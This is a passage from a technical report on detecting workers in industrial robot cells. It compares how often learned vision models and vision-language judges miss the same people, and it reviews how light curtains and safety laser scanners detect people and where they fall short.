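| Tri-PointPainting | All three | 51.4 / 45.0 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| PaintFusion | All three | 65.4 / 62.4 | 18.4 / 0.2 |

No detector scored above 0.3 on people lying down when its training data included none. The failure was in the learned recogniser that interprets the measurements, not in the sensors, since a body on the floor still reflects laser light and gives off heat. Using a colour camera for the judge and a lidar for the monitor therefore gives little protection to a collapsed worker if neither layer's recogniser has learned what a person lying down looks like.

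The detectors' overall scores barely reflect their failure to recognise unusual poses. PV-RCNN's score rose by about a point when it lost the ability to find people lying down. A buyer who compared detectors only by overall score could easily choose one that cannot recognise a person on the floor.

Extra sensors did not help detect people lying down, even when all the detectors had been trained on examples. PaintFusion, the team's own three-sensor design, had the best overall score, but CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored highest on people lying down. CenterPoint scored 23.8 on them and 62.5 on people walking.

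Several features of the experiment limit how far its numbers apply to a robot cell. The training data deliberately contained no lying people, whereas a real training set probably contains a few. The test counted only people 5 to 30 m from the sensors, much farther away than a worker beside a robot arm. The strict overlap rule also gives no credit to a detector that puts an upright box around a lying person, although a robot might still stop for that detection. The three PointPainting versions had almost no detection ability to begin with, so the collapse is most informative in the other seven.

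The labels depended partly on image recognition. Software grouped the lidar points into clusters and kept only the clusters that overlapped a detection in the colour or thermal image. People then corrected the results. If both image detectors missed a person, that person could be absent from the dataset unless somebody added them.

Some poses are also difficult for purely physical reasons. *RadPose* (2026) describes a system that estimates body poses from reflected radio waves, and most of its failures involved activities such as sitting and squatting. In these poses the joints are close together, so their echoes merge and one part of the body blocks another. Training on more examples of squatting people might help only a little, because a single radio sensor does not receive enough detail to separate the joints.

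### How far better training data can repair the gap

More training images help only if they contain the missing poses. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor et al., 2017) tested four detectors in orange and apple orchards on people who were falling, lying down or standing on ladders. All four did worse on these people than on people in ordinary poses. One detector's detection rate, averaged over several strictness settings, fell from 48.8% to 14.0%.

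The team then trained its own detector on different mixtures of images. Unusual poses made up about 1 in 17 of the orange-grove images and 1 in 6 of the apple-orchard images.

| Training images | Detection rate on unusual poses |
|---|---|
| Orange grove | 13.0% |
| Apple orchard | 37.6% |
| Both | 41.1% |
| Both, plus city pedestrians | 38.1% |

Adding thousands of city pedestrians, nearly all of them upright, did not help. The orchards differ in other ways, such as weed height, so the share of unusual poses may not explain the whole difference between the first two rows. The team also used mannequins for the falling and lying poses to avoid endangering volunteers.

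Real falls beside machines are rare and nobody can ethically stage them, so fall datasets are small. *Vision-based Human Fall Detection Systems using Deep Learning* (2022), a review, describes one recorded by a robot-mounted camera, with only 1,072 labelled falls from eight environments.

As a cheaper first step, Agarwal and colleagues recommend applying the strict filter only to pose labels and keeping the boxes to train a human detector, because a person's box can be correct even when the joint estimates are poor. This would recover examples a company already owns, but the team has not tested whether it improves detection. It would not recover people the first detector missed.

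Computer-generated people can supply poses that are dangerous or difficult to film. *Human Pose Estimation in Trampoline Gymnastics* (2026) describes several such datasets, including one for wheelchair users, whom standard collections also cover poorly. So far, synthetic images work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. In *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), a pose estimator scored 0.746 when trained on real images, 0.449 when trained on synthetic images and 0.761 when trained on both. The gain of 0.015 comes from a single training run of each kind. Because the scores cover all poses together, the benefit for rare ones could be larger. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested whether their rendered workers improve detection in real footage.

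If both suppliers fix the gap, the joint miss rate falls because fewer workers are hard to detect. But if both buy the same synthetic dataset, any pose missing from it becomes a new shared gap.

### Stopping for any object, recognised or not

The monitor can measure an object's distance without identifying it as a person. Like the depth-image check described earlier, it could stop for any unexpected object, a method known as class-agnostic detection. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025), for example, groups lidar points into objects without classifying them and brakes if one is on course for a collision.

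*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a vehicle in which a learned detector finds people and other known classes, while a separate program groups all the lidar points that rise above the ground. If a group matches nothing the learned detector found, the vehicle still tracks it as an unknown object. Even if the learned detector had never encountered a kneeling person, the second program could still register that something was there.

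This addresses the training-data gap better than adding images does, because it doesn't depend on anyone having collected images of the right pose. However, the vehicle's software removes the ground before it detects objects. Someone lying down may rise only 20 to 30 cm above the floor, so a ground filter with too high a cutoff could remove them too, just as a safety laser scanner's beam can pass above them.

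False stops are the main drawback. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) points out that a vehicle that cannot distinguish people from objects cannot give people larger safety zones or slow down specifically for them. In a robot cell, the safe choice is to treat every unknown object as a person who might walk towards the robot. With the earlier speed-limit settings, a trolley left 1 m from the arm would restrict the arm to about 0.56 m/s until somebody moved the trolley.

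Engineers could reduce these stops by having the software add stationary objects to its model of the empty cell. But if it does so after one minute, it will also add an unconscious worker. It is safer to require a person to inspect the cell and confirm that a new object is harmless before the software adds it.

Ono's camera is a compromise between recognising people and stopping for everything. It detects clothing from how common fabrics reflect four bands of light, whatever the shape of the body. On clothes laid on the ground to simulate disaster victims, it reached an average precision of 93.5%, while the best version of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, reached 53.8%. In ordinary scenes, the camera reached only 34%, compared with up to 97.8% for YOLOv5. The two methods perform poorly in different scenes, and under Littlewood and Miller's model this kind of diversity makes them less likely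 to fail together.

The comparison overstates the problem for real people because the simulated victims were empty clothes. When Ono filmed a person on a swing, the larger versions of YOLOv5 performed as well as they had in ordinary scenes. The clothing camera depends on ambient light, can miss clothes that resemble the background, and could mistake a jacket on a hook for a worker.

In these tests, YOLOv5 often detected the smaller bundle of clothes but labelled it a dog. A monitor that discards every label except "person" would treat that part of the cell as empty, although its detector had found something there.

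Designers can also lose the benefit of class-agnostic detection when they combine it with a learned model. The robot in *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) keeps a lidar candidate on its list of moving obstacles only if an image model also marks that spot as a movable object. This reduces false alarms from posts and other fixed objects, but it also removes a crouching person from the list if the image model fails to recognise them. As with two cameras, a detection by either the lidar or the image model should be enough to stop the robot.

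## How often different vision models miss the same things

A second sensor costs money and takes up space, so a designer may prefer to keep the single overhead camera and give each layer a different vision model. In most published comparisons, different models fail on the same images far more often than they would by chance, although their mistakes differ somewhat.

### Error consistency

Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images. Each gets 100 wrong, and both are wrong on 60 of the same images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10.

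| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Model A wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 920 images, so their observed agreement is 0.92. Most of that is unremarkable, because two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the term error consistency for agreement beyond chance, and measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

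κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A κ of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means both models are wrong on exactly the same images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the numerator of κ is twice the covariance between the two models' results, so κ measures the same kind of dependence as the covariance term in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

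For two layers with the same miss rate p, rearranging the definition gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p² + κp(1 − p)

When misses are rare, κ has almost the same effect as the beta factor. In the example, model B is right on 40 of the 100 images that model A gets wrong. If their errors were independent, B would be right on 90.

Kappa can mislead when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, the monitor misses 10 and the judge misses the same 10 plus 90 others. The judge catches nobody the monitor missed, yet κ is only 0.17. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a model's κ with human observers necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ for a very accurate detector is therefore weak evidence of independence, and a safety test should also report the four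 counts.

### What earlier image classifiers had in common

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors overlapped more with one another than people's errors did in all three tests. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 121 layers and one with 18. If two safety layers had equal miss rates and a κ that high, the second would miss at least 79% of the people the first missed.

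In a follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) examined whether the overlap came from the networks' design or their training data. The table gives κ between a standard network, ResNet-50, and two alternatives. One is VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs. The other is a second ResNet-50, trained on copies of those photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings.

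| Test images | Different design, same data | Same design, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Changing the training data lowered κ more than changing the network's design in every test, though the difference was small for silhouettes. Part of the drop may come from unequal accuracy, since a network trained on repainted photographs probably does much better on repainted test images. Repainting is also a more drastic change than buying a second collection of ordinary photographs.

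The 2021 study's proposed explanation is that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) gives an example of a shortcut in which a ResNet-50 mistook a fly for a bee in about 0.001% of generated pictures, but in 0.72% when the fly was on a flower. The paper also found that failures generated for one classifier carried over to others with different designs. A person detector could similarly learn to rely on an upright outline.

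Separate training data may not be enough either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, varied the networks' training data, design and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks' errors had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different two-dimensional views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the errors were still not independent. The experiments used small academic image sets, so the 0.60 figure does not transfer to a robot cell, but the results support spending money on a second viewpoint before a second model.

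Some evidence suggests weaker links. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys. It attributes the higher values in earlier work to biases in the decoders, the final stage that turns a network's internal features into an answer. If that is right, two models with different final stages may share fewer errors than the 2020 results suggest.

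### Shared image encoders in current models

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), the most common encoders use CLIP's training method, which teaches an encoder to match pictures with their captions. Many later models use SigLIP, a variation on the same method. Judges from two suppliers can therefore start from the same encoder, or from encoders trained in similar ways.

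Person detectors are starting to use this training too. *CLIP-Joint-Detect* (2025) reports that adding a similar image-and-text objective to YOLO11 detectors raised the smallest version's COCO score by 3.7 points, to 43.2. The training could also make the detector's errors more like the judge's, but the paper does not appear to test this.

Two layers can each miss fewer people and still have more joint misses if κ rises. For example, if both layers miss 1% of people and κ is 0.3, there are about 3.1 joint misses per 1,000 people. If new training cuts each layer's miss rate to 0.8% but raises κ to 0.5, joint misses increase to about 4.0 per 1,000.

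The most direct evidence of a link between current models comes from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much a model's answer probabilities changed. For each of six models, the change was negligible on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the test.

The models tended to ignore the blur on the same questions. The average rank correlation across all pairs was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was 0.51 within a model family and 0.37 between families, even though the models used CLIP, SigLIP or encoders trained by their own developers. POPE is the test most like asking a judge whether a worker is in the cell, because its questions are about whether a named object is in the picture. The average correlation on POPE was 0.55.

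Zhang attributes the agreement between families to a shared style of pretraining, but the study did not test this by varying the pretraining. A model that ignores the blur is also not necessarily wrong. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the questions where blurring had the least effect and on none where it had the most. On another test the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% where blurring had the least effect and 25% where it had the most.

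Zhang shows six examples that three models all answered wrongly with over 99% confidence, including cases where they answered that a visible object was absent. A rule that stops the robot when a model's confidence is low would not have caught these errors.

### Evidence that a second model can catch some misses

Two layers that share an encoder can still make different mistakes, because the encoder may record information that the rest of the model fails to use. Zhang trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for 83 questions where blurring had little effect. The classifiers distinguished blurred from clear pictures 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

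Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Encoded but Unused*. They tested two fairly small models on more than 6,000 images, asking about object properties such as colour or material. By their estimate, the model had encoded the necessary evidence but not used it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. A person detector that processed the same encoded image differently might therefore find a worker the judge had overlooked. Neither study tested this, and such a detector would not help if the crates hid the worker from the camera.

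Encoders also have different weaknesses. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP models distinguished a true caption from a heavily altered one in 96% to 98% of cases, while SigLIP and SigLIP2 models did so in 12% to 77%.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training goals matter. The study tested 58 vision models on photographs with unusual distortions, two of which covered most of the object. The paper gives κ only between models and people, with a maximum of about 0.45, but its accuracy figures set limits on how much two models' errors can overlap.

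| Model | Accuracy with geometric shapes over the object | Accuracy with small picture patches over the object |
|---|---|---|
| Large model with CLIP training | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| BEiT-v2, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures | 11.8% | 43.8% |

The CLIP model and BEiT-v2 could each catch a substantial share of the other's errors. Even if their errors overlapped as much as these figures allow, the CLIP model would still have been right on 49% of the shape-covered pictures that BEiT-v2 got wrong, and BEiT-v2 would have been right on 27% of the patch-covered pictures that the CLIP model got wrong.

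The benefit may be smaller in a robot cell. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identified heavily covered objects from the visible background, such as water around a boat. The background in the example cell is the same whether or not a worker is there, so it would not help a model detect one.

### Asking the same model again

Running the judge twice on the same image takes fewer resources than adding another model, but the two answers are not very independent. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to follow a spiral line and name the eight coloured dots along it in order. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K3, which are recent but not the strongest available in late 2026. Each model attempted every image three times.

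Between runs of the same model, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, despite the huge number of possible sequences. Most of the errors were therefore systematic, and a vote among repeated runs would often return the same wrong answer.

The accuracy figures show some joint failures, although these κ values do not measure agreement between different models. On the tightest spirals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B both scored 0% in every run, so both failed on every image, while people scored 98.6%. Kappa between the two models cannot be calculated there because the expected agreement is 1.

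Changing how a model works on the image can help more than repeating the question. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4 improved by 55.5 percentage points on the tightest spirals, though most of the other models gained little. Detailed instructions for tracing the line did not help much either. When reasoning, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 3,443 tokens (pieces of text) per image on those spirals, which would probably make it too slow to stop a robot when someone walks in.

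### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have run a person detector and a vision-language judge on the same frames and counted the people both missed. The tests of YOLO11s and OWLv2 on rendered workers come close, but they give separate results for each detector.

Most of the κ values above come from image classification, where every picture contains an object and the model has to name it. Two classifiers can both be wrong and still give different answers, which would reveal a problem, but two safety layers that miss the same worker both report an empty cell, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

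Models can also agree because they share a bias. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye-test charts. Agreement between the models was modest overall, but on one chart, where every symbol pointed right, they shared a bias towards answering "right", so their majority answer could be correct even if they had not read the symbols. Similarly, a judge and a monitor that both tend to report "nobody there" would agree and score well on footage of a mostly empty cell.

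The missing test therefore has to use frames that contain people, and report how many people were detected by both layers, only the monitor, only the judge, and neither. The most useful result would be the share of the monitor's misses that the judge caught, with separate figures for hidden, badly lit and oddly posed workers.

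## How laser scanners and light curtains detect people, and what they miss

A second vision model may find some workers the first one misses, but neither can find a worker who is not in the camera's image. A separate sensor that uses no camera and does not need to recognise people can be used instead. Light curtains and safety laser scanners have guarded machines this way for decades, but they also have blind spots, some of which the camera shares.

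### Light curtains

A light curtain is a pair of upright bars, one on each side of an opening. One bar sends a row of parallel infrared beams to a receiver in the other. If a worker reaches through, their hand blocks at least one beam, and the curtain switches off its safety outputs. The robot's safety controller then stops the arm.

A light curtain's resolution is the diameter of the thinnest test rod that always interrupts a beam, and it depends on the width and spacing of the beams. *Light curtains / light grids* (2020), a safety flyer from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), gives resolutions of 14 mm for detecting fingers and 20 mm for detecting hands.

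The curtain reacts in the same way to a hand, a falling box or a kneeling worker. Most faults also produce a stop, because a burnt-out emitter, a broken cable or dirt on a receiver prevents the expected light from arriving. The danger is that light may still reach a receiver when its direct path is blocked. A polished panel beside the opening can reflect a beam around a hand, and a neighbouring curtain of the same type can shine into the receiver. ISSA therefore tells users to check that both are far enough away.

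### Safety laser scanners

A safety laser scanner measures distances across a flat, fan-shaped area. SICK's *microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the manual for an industrial model, describes the process:

1. The scanner sends out a short pulse of infrared light, which a rotating mirror directs across the floor.
2. If the pulse hits an object, some of the light scatters back.
3. The scanner calculates the distance from the delay. A leg 2 m away returns the pulse after about 13 billionths of a second.
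4. The mirror turns slightly and the scanner repeats the measurement, covering up to 275° in 30 or 40 milliseconds.
5. If an object appears in the protective field, by default in two successive scans, the scanner switches off its safety outputs.

The installer draws the protective field in software, so its outline can follow a bench or a wall. The field reaches up to 4 m or 5.5 m, depending on the version. The scanner can also monitor a warning field up to 40 m away, but SICK forbids using that field for safety tasks. In designs like the one Bajrami and colleagues modelled, an outer warning field slows the robot. With this scanner, only the stop triggered by the inner field would be safety-rated.

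### Blocked beams and blocked views

If a misplaced stack of crates hides a worker from the overhead camera, the human detector finds nobody and the robot keeps running. A stack that stands in a light curtain's beams or a scanner's protective field stops the robot, whether or not there is a worker behind it.

A camera-based monitor like the one in the example cell allows full speed unless it finds a person, whereas a light curtain allows motion only while light from every active beam arrives. An obstruction can therefore hide a person from the camera and leave the robot running at full speed, but an obstruction that blocks a light curtain's beam stops the robot.

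A laser scanner needs some light to reflect back from a person, but it does not have to recognise them as a person. If a worker's trousers absorbed nearly all the infrared light, the scanner might detect nothing there. SICK warns that its scanner does not detect transparent objects.

Standards and manufacturers limit this risk. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the current standard for safety laser scanners, sets the minimum share of light a material must reflect to count in the detection tests. The scanner also measures how dirty its front cover is. An extra plexiglass screen could defeat that check, so SICK tells installers to keep even transparent objects out of the light's path.

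Scanners can also monitor a reference contour, a fixed surface such as a door frame or the floor that the installer selects. The scanner stops the robot if the measured distance to this surface changes by more than a set tolerance. SICK recommends 65 mm in each direction. The contour is mainly used to detect whether someone has moved the scanner, but the loss of an expected reflection also triggers a stop. National and international standards require or recommend a reference contour when the scan plane is upright. A horizontal field over open floor often has none, and detection then depends more on the light returning from the worker.

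### What the safety rating covers

The IEC 61496 series sets requirements for these devices, with general rules in Part 1, light curtains in Part 2 and laser scanners in Part 3. It groups devices into Types, which limit the Performance Level (PL) a safety function can reach with the device. Type 2 supports up to PL c, Type 3 up to PL d and Type 4 up to PL e. Light curtains are Type 2 or Type 4. Laser scanners are usually Type 3, and SICK gives PL d for its protective field.

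DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that users have sometimes equated these Types with the Categories of control systems. The similar numbering makes them easy to confuse, but a Type 3 scanner does not turn the rest of the stopping circuit into a Category 3 system.

Both devices test themselves while they run. The SICK scanner periodically tests each of its two safety outputs. The controller has to evaluate both outputs so that one stuck output does not keep the robot moving.

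A Performance Level alone does not measure how often a system detects people. The IEC product standard partly addresses this for scanners by requiring tests with specified objects, interfering light, different backgrounds and a second scanner nearby. Detection in these tests means registering an object of a given size and reflectivity. The standard excludes complex classification of what the object is.

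That narrower task is much easier to verify. A technician can move a rod through a light curtain at different heights and angles and check whether the outputs switch off, whereas no single test object represents every person, pose and lighting condition a human detector might encounter. The rod test does not show that the curtain is in the right place, however, and the IEC standard does not specify the position or shape of the detection zone.

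### How far away each device has to be

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, covers positioning. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its main formula as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the distance from the detection zone to the danger, K is the person's speed, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. D_DS is how far part of the body can get past the device before it reacts, and Z covers extras such as measurement error. The formula resembles the separation formula used earlier but has no term for the robot's own movement, because S is measured to the edge of the whole area the robot can reach.

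Suppose the robot in the example cell still needs 0.4 s in total to stop. The designer compares an upright curtain with 30 mm resolution and a scanner that scans a horizontal plane 300 mm above the floor. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), an unaltered reprint of the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, contains the older formulas. All values below are in millimetres.

| | Light curtain | Laser scanner |
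|---|---|---|
| Approach at 1,600 mm/s for 0.4 s | 640 | 640 |
| Reach allowance, 2010 edition | 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 | 1,200 − 0.4 × 300 = 1,080 |
| **Distance, 2010 edition** | **768** | **1,720** |
| Reach allowance, 2024 edition | 128 | 1,200 |
| Measurement allowance for this scanner | – | 65 |
| **Distance, 2024 edition** | **768** | **1,905** |

For the curtain, the designer first has to use 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a reaching hand, which gives 928 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows a second calculation at walking speed. A curtain with 14 mm resolution needs no reach allowance, but a hand can pass further between the beams as the gaps widen, and the factor of 8 accounts for that extra distance.

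The revision appears to leave the curtain's figure unchanged. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the new allowance for resolutions between 40 and 55 mm as 12 × (d − 40) + 208. At 40 mm this equals 208 mm, the same result as the older formula, which suggests that the rule for finer curtains has not changed.

The scanner's figure is higher in the new edition, which uses flat-rate values for a horizontal field. Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025) that these values replace the earlier calculation. DGUV gives 1,200 mm for a person bending forward with an outstretched arm, depending on the height of the plane. A plane 300 mm above the floor most likely needs the full amount. ISO 10218-2:2025 still cites the 2010 edition, so a robot builder may encounter both results, and the larger one is safer.

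SICK requires another 350 mm if a retroreflector, which sends light straight back to its source, is within 6 m of the field. This brings the total for the scanner in the example to 2,255 mm.

The assumed walking speed of 1,600 mm/s has some experimental support. DGUV describes an older test that confirmed it, in which 20 people worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot. But ISO excludes running, jumping and falling. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s the robot needs to stop, so they could pass the curtain and reach the arm while it is still moving. A camera-based monitor that assumes the same walking speed has the same weakness.

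These sensors are unsuitable for machines that take too long to stop. If a machine takes 2 s to stop, a light curtain would have to be more than 3.3 m from the danger. According to Process Online's *Electrosensitive protective devices for safe machines*, machines that need impractically long distances require physical guards instead.

### Reaching over and under a curtain

The 768 mm result assumes the worker reaches through the curtain, but they might also reach over it. If parts of the robot can be anywhere up to 1.8 m above the floor and the curtain is 1.6 m high, the largest addition for reaching over in the 2010 edition's table is 750 mm, and the required distance becomes 1,390 mm. Raising the curtain to 2 m removes that addition. Erdorf says the 2024 edition keeps the same table.

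The new edition also adds an allowance for reaching under the curtain, which the older one largely left out. A curtain that starts 200 mm above the floor can stop a person from crawling in but still leave room for an arm, so a designer who wants the short distance has to bring the lowest beam close to the floor or fill the gap with a guard.

Some openings have a few widely spaced beams that detect only a whole body. Erdorf says the 2024 edition limits the gap between beams to 400 mm because people could climb through wider ones. The lowest beam must be no higher than 200 mm and the highest no lower than 900 mm, so the beams of a two-beam device would be too far apart. Because these grids do not detect an arm, the older formula adds 850 mm for reach, which would bring the required distance in the example to 1,490 mm.

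### Who the scan plane misses

A scanner measures one thin slice of the room. A plane 300 mm above the floor crosses the shins of a standing or crouching worker and the thighs of one who kneels upright. A person detector may miss the crouching or kneeling worker because these poses are unusual, but the scanner can detect either from a leg alone. It can still miss a person who is behind an object or above or below the plane.

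If the scanner is under the bench, directly below the robot, the parts bin is 0.4 m away and 0.6 m wide, so it blocks a wedge of about 74°, more than a quarter of the scanner's view. The scanner would detect the bin as an intrusion, so the installer has to leave the bin and the space behind it out of the protective field. A worker could then approach through that wedge without the scanner detecting them. With crates on the bin, a worker kneeling behind it would also be hidden from the camera.

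One object causes this joint miss by two different sensors. A scanner on the other side of the bin, facing the robot, would detect the worker. SICK tells installers to keep obstacles out of the scanner's view and to add other protection where they cannot. Installers can at least notice the problem during setup, because the bin stops the robot until somebody changes the field. Crates left elsewhere in the field later also stop the robot.

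Detecting a person who is lying down is another shared weakness. DGUV describes a trial in which 43 pupils aged 14 or over tried to crawl under an invisible detection zone set at different heights.

| Height of the zone | Pupils who got underneath |
|---|---|
| 300 mm | 41 of 43 |
| 250 mm | 30 of 41 |
| 200 mm | 1 |

Ten adults in an earlier trial gave similar results. The pupils were chosen as a difficult case because the standard covers people from age 14 and smaller bodies fit through more easily. A motionless adult may also lie flatter or higher than somebody crawling. Even so, a plane at 300 mm can easily pass over a body that a person detector also fails to recognise.

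Lowering the plane to 200 mm would close much of this gap. The 2024 edition already sets that limit for devices that only detect whole-body access, and it allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment supports it. But ankles are thinner than calves. At a resolution of 70 mm, the beams can pass on either side of an ankle, so SICK requires a resolution of 50 mm for planes lower than 300 mm. A finer resolution can shorten the scanner's range or slow its response.

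A scanner stops the robot when it detects a worker's legs, but if the worker then collapses, the scanner may no longer detect them. If the robot restarts automatically, it will move beside an unconscious person. A restart interlock prevents this by keeping the robot stopped until somebody presses a reset button.

Of these cases, leaning over the plane is covered best, because the allowance of 1,080 or 1,200 mm is based on a worker bending forward and reaching in. The allowance does not cover someone who climbs onto the bench from a side without a protective field. An overhead camera would have a clear view of that person and could detect them when the scanner does not.

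### People who are already inside

A light curtain detects a worker crossing it, but once the worker has passed through, the beams reconnect and the curtain's state is the same as if nobody had entered. In the example, the 768 mm between the curtain and the danger leaves plenty of room to stand. The Bureau of Indian Standards therefore calls for extra presence sensing or another solution wherever someone could remain undetected in that space.

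The usual measure is again a restart interlock. The reset button has to be out of reach from inside the cell, and the 2024 edition requires the designer to calculate how far away it must be. The person pressing the button must also be able to see that nobody is in the cell. But crates that hide a kneeling worker from the camera may also hide the worker from a colleague at the button. A curtain with a manual reset can then fail for the same reason as the camera, because the last check depends on someone's view of the floor.

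A horizontal scanner inside the curtain would reduce that dependence. The separation distances in ISO 13855 do not apply to a device used only to detect people already inside, so this scanner would not need the 1.9 m approach zone. The curtain would stop the robot when somebody enters, and the scanner would block a restart while they remain in its plane.

### Dust, sunlight and false stops

Airborne dust weakens a camera image and can make a person harder to detect. It also scatters a laser scanner's pulses, but this will probably cause a false stop, because the scanner registers something in the field. According to SICK, welding equipment, condensation and nearby lasers can also cause false stops.

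Requiring a scanner to detect an object in more successive scans before it stops the robot filters out many false alarms. But a walking person advances another 64 mm during each extra 40 ms scan, so the designer has to enlarge the protective field to match. Some scanners also process their measurements to ignore dust and dazzling light.

How a scanner will respond to sunlight is less certain. Like a time-of-flight camera, it works in darkness, but the sun's infrared light can interfere with it. The IEC standard specifies tests with several kinds of interfering light but does not cover outdoor use, and SICK excludes outdoor use of its scanner. Low sun through a loading door could blind the overhead camera while the scanner either keeps working or stops the robot. An indoor rating does not establish what happens in direct sun, so a designer should test the scanner at that door at the time of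 day when the sunlight is worst.

False stops are safer than misses in the moment, but frequent ones can weaken protection over time. DGUV warns that they give workers a reason to tamper with the device. For example, workers may eventually bypass a sensor that stops the robot every time dust blows past.

### Muting, blanking and wrong settings

Some robot cells have to let material through a light curtain. With muting, the control system temporarily suspends the curtain's protective function, for example while a conveyor carries in a pallet. A worker who walks in beside the pallet may then go undetected. IEC 62046, the standard on applying these devices, covers how to arrange muting sensors and prevent misuse, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*.

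Muting can also make separate sensors fail together. If the muting is controlled by software that uses the overhead camera, such as a vision-language judge, a worker the software misses can also lose the light curtain's protection. NVIDIA's forklift arrangement has the same weakness.

Blanking is safer in this respect. The light curtain permanently ignores the beams that a fixed machine part blocks, but ISSA explains that it still checks that they stay blocked. If the part is no longer there and light gets through, the machine stops. A mechanical guard has to close any gap beside the part.

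The most ordinary weakness is poor installation. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users of scanners on transport vehicles and warehouse trucks often ignored the extra distances specified by manufacturers or did not understand how the scanners worked, which left an unprotected strip along the edge of the field. The summary gives no error rate, and a fixed robot cell is simpler than a moving vehicle, so it shows only that the mistake happens, not how often it happens in robot cells.

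Pilz (2017) says that many existing installations have never had a distance calculation or suitable testing. Ray (2021), in *Lighting's vital role in safe HMI*, writes that inspectors from the testing company TÜV SÜD often find neglected devices. Both companies sell inspection services, so they have a commercial interest in reporting these problems. Guidance on inspection and testing has long been available. *Application of electro-sensitive protective equipment using light curtains and light beam devices* (1999), a free guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers both.

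Stopping times also change. Pilz lists mechanical wear, faster machine settings and fluctuating air pressure as reasons why a safety distance that was once sufficient may become too short. Every extra 0.1 s of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance. If the designer uses the same outdated stopping time for the scanner and the camera-based monitor, both will detect the worker but stop the robot too late.

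### The causes compared

The table compares the example cell's camera with a horizontal scanner at 300 mm and an upright light curtain at the entrance. "Overlap" means that the same cause could plausibly make both the camera and at least one of the other two devices fail to protect the worker.

| Cause | Camera and its software | Laser scanner | Light curtain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crates on the floor | May hide a worker | Stops if they are in the field | Stops if they block a beam | No, if they are in the field or beams |
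| Fixed bin with crates on top | May hide a worker | May miss a worker in its shadow | Detects entry only | Yes |
| Darkness | May lose the worker | Uses its own light | Uses its own light | No |
| Direct sunlight | May lose the worker | Probably works or stops, but needs a test | Probably works or stops, but needs a test | Uncertain |
| Dirt on the sensor | May miss the worker | Checks its own cover | Stops if too little light arrives | Same cause, different result |
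| Clothing that absorbs infrared | Can leave gaps in some depth images | May receive too little light | Clothing still blocks the beam | Possible with the scanner |
| Kneeling or crouching | Detector may not recognise the person | Detects a leg | Detects entry | No, outside any shadow |
| Lying on the floor | Detector may not recognise the person | Plane may pass above | Detects entry only | Yes |
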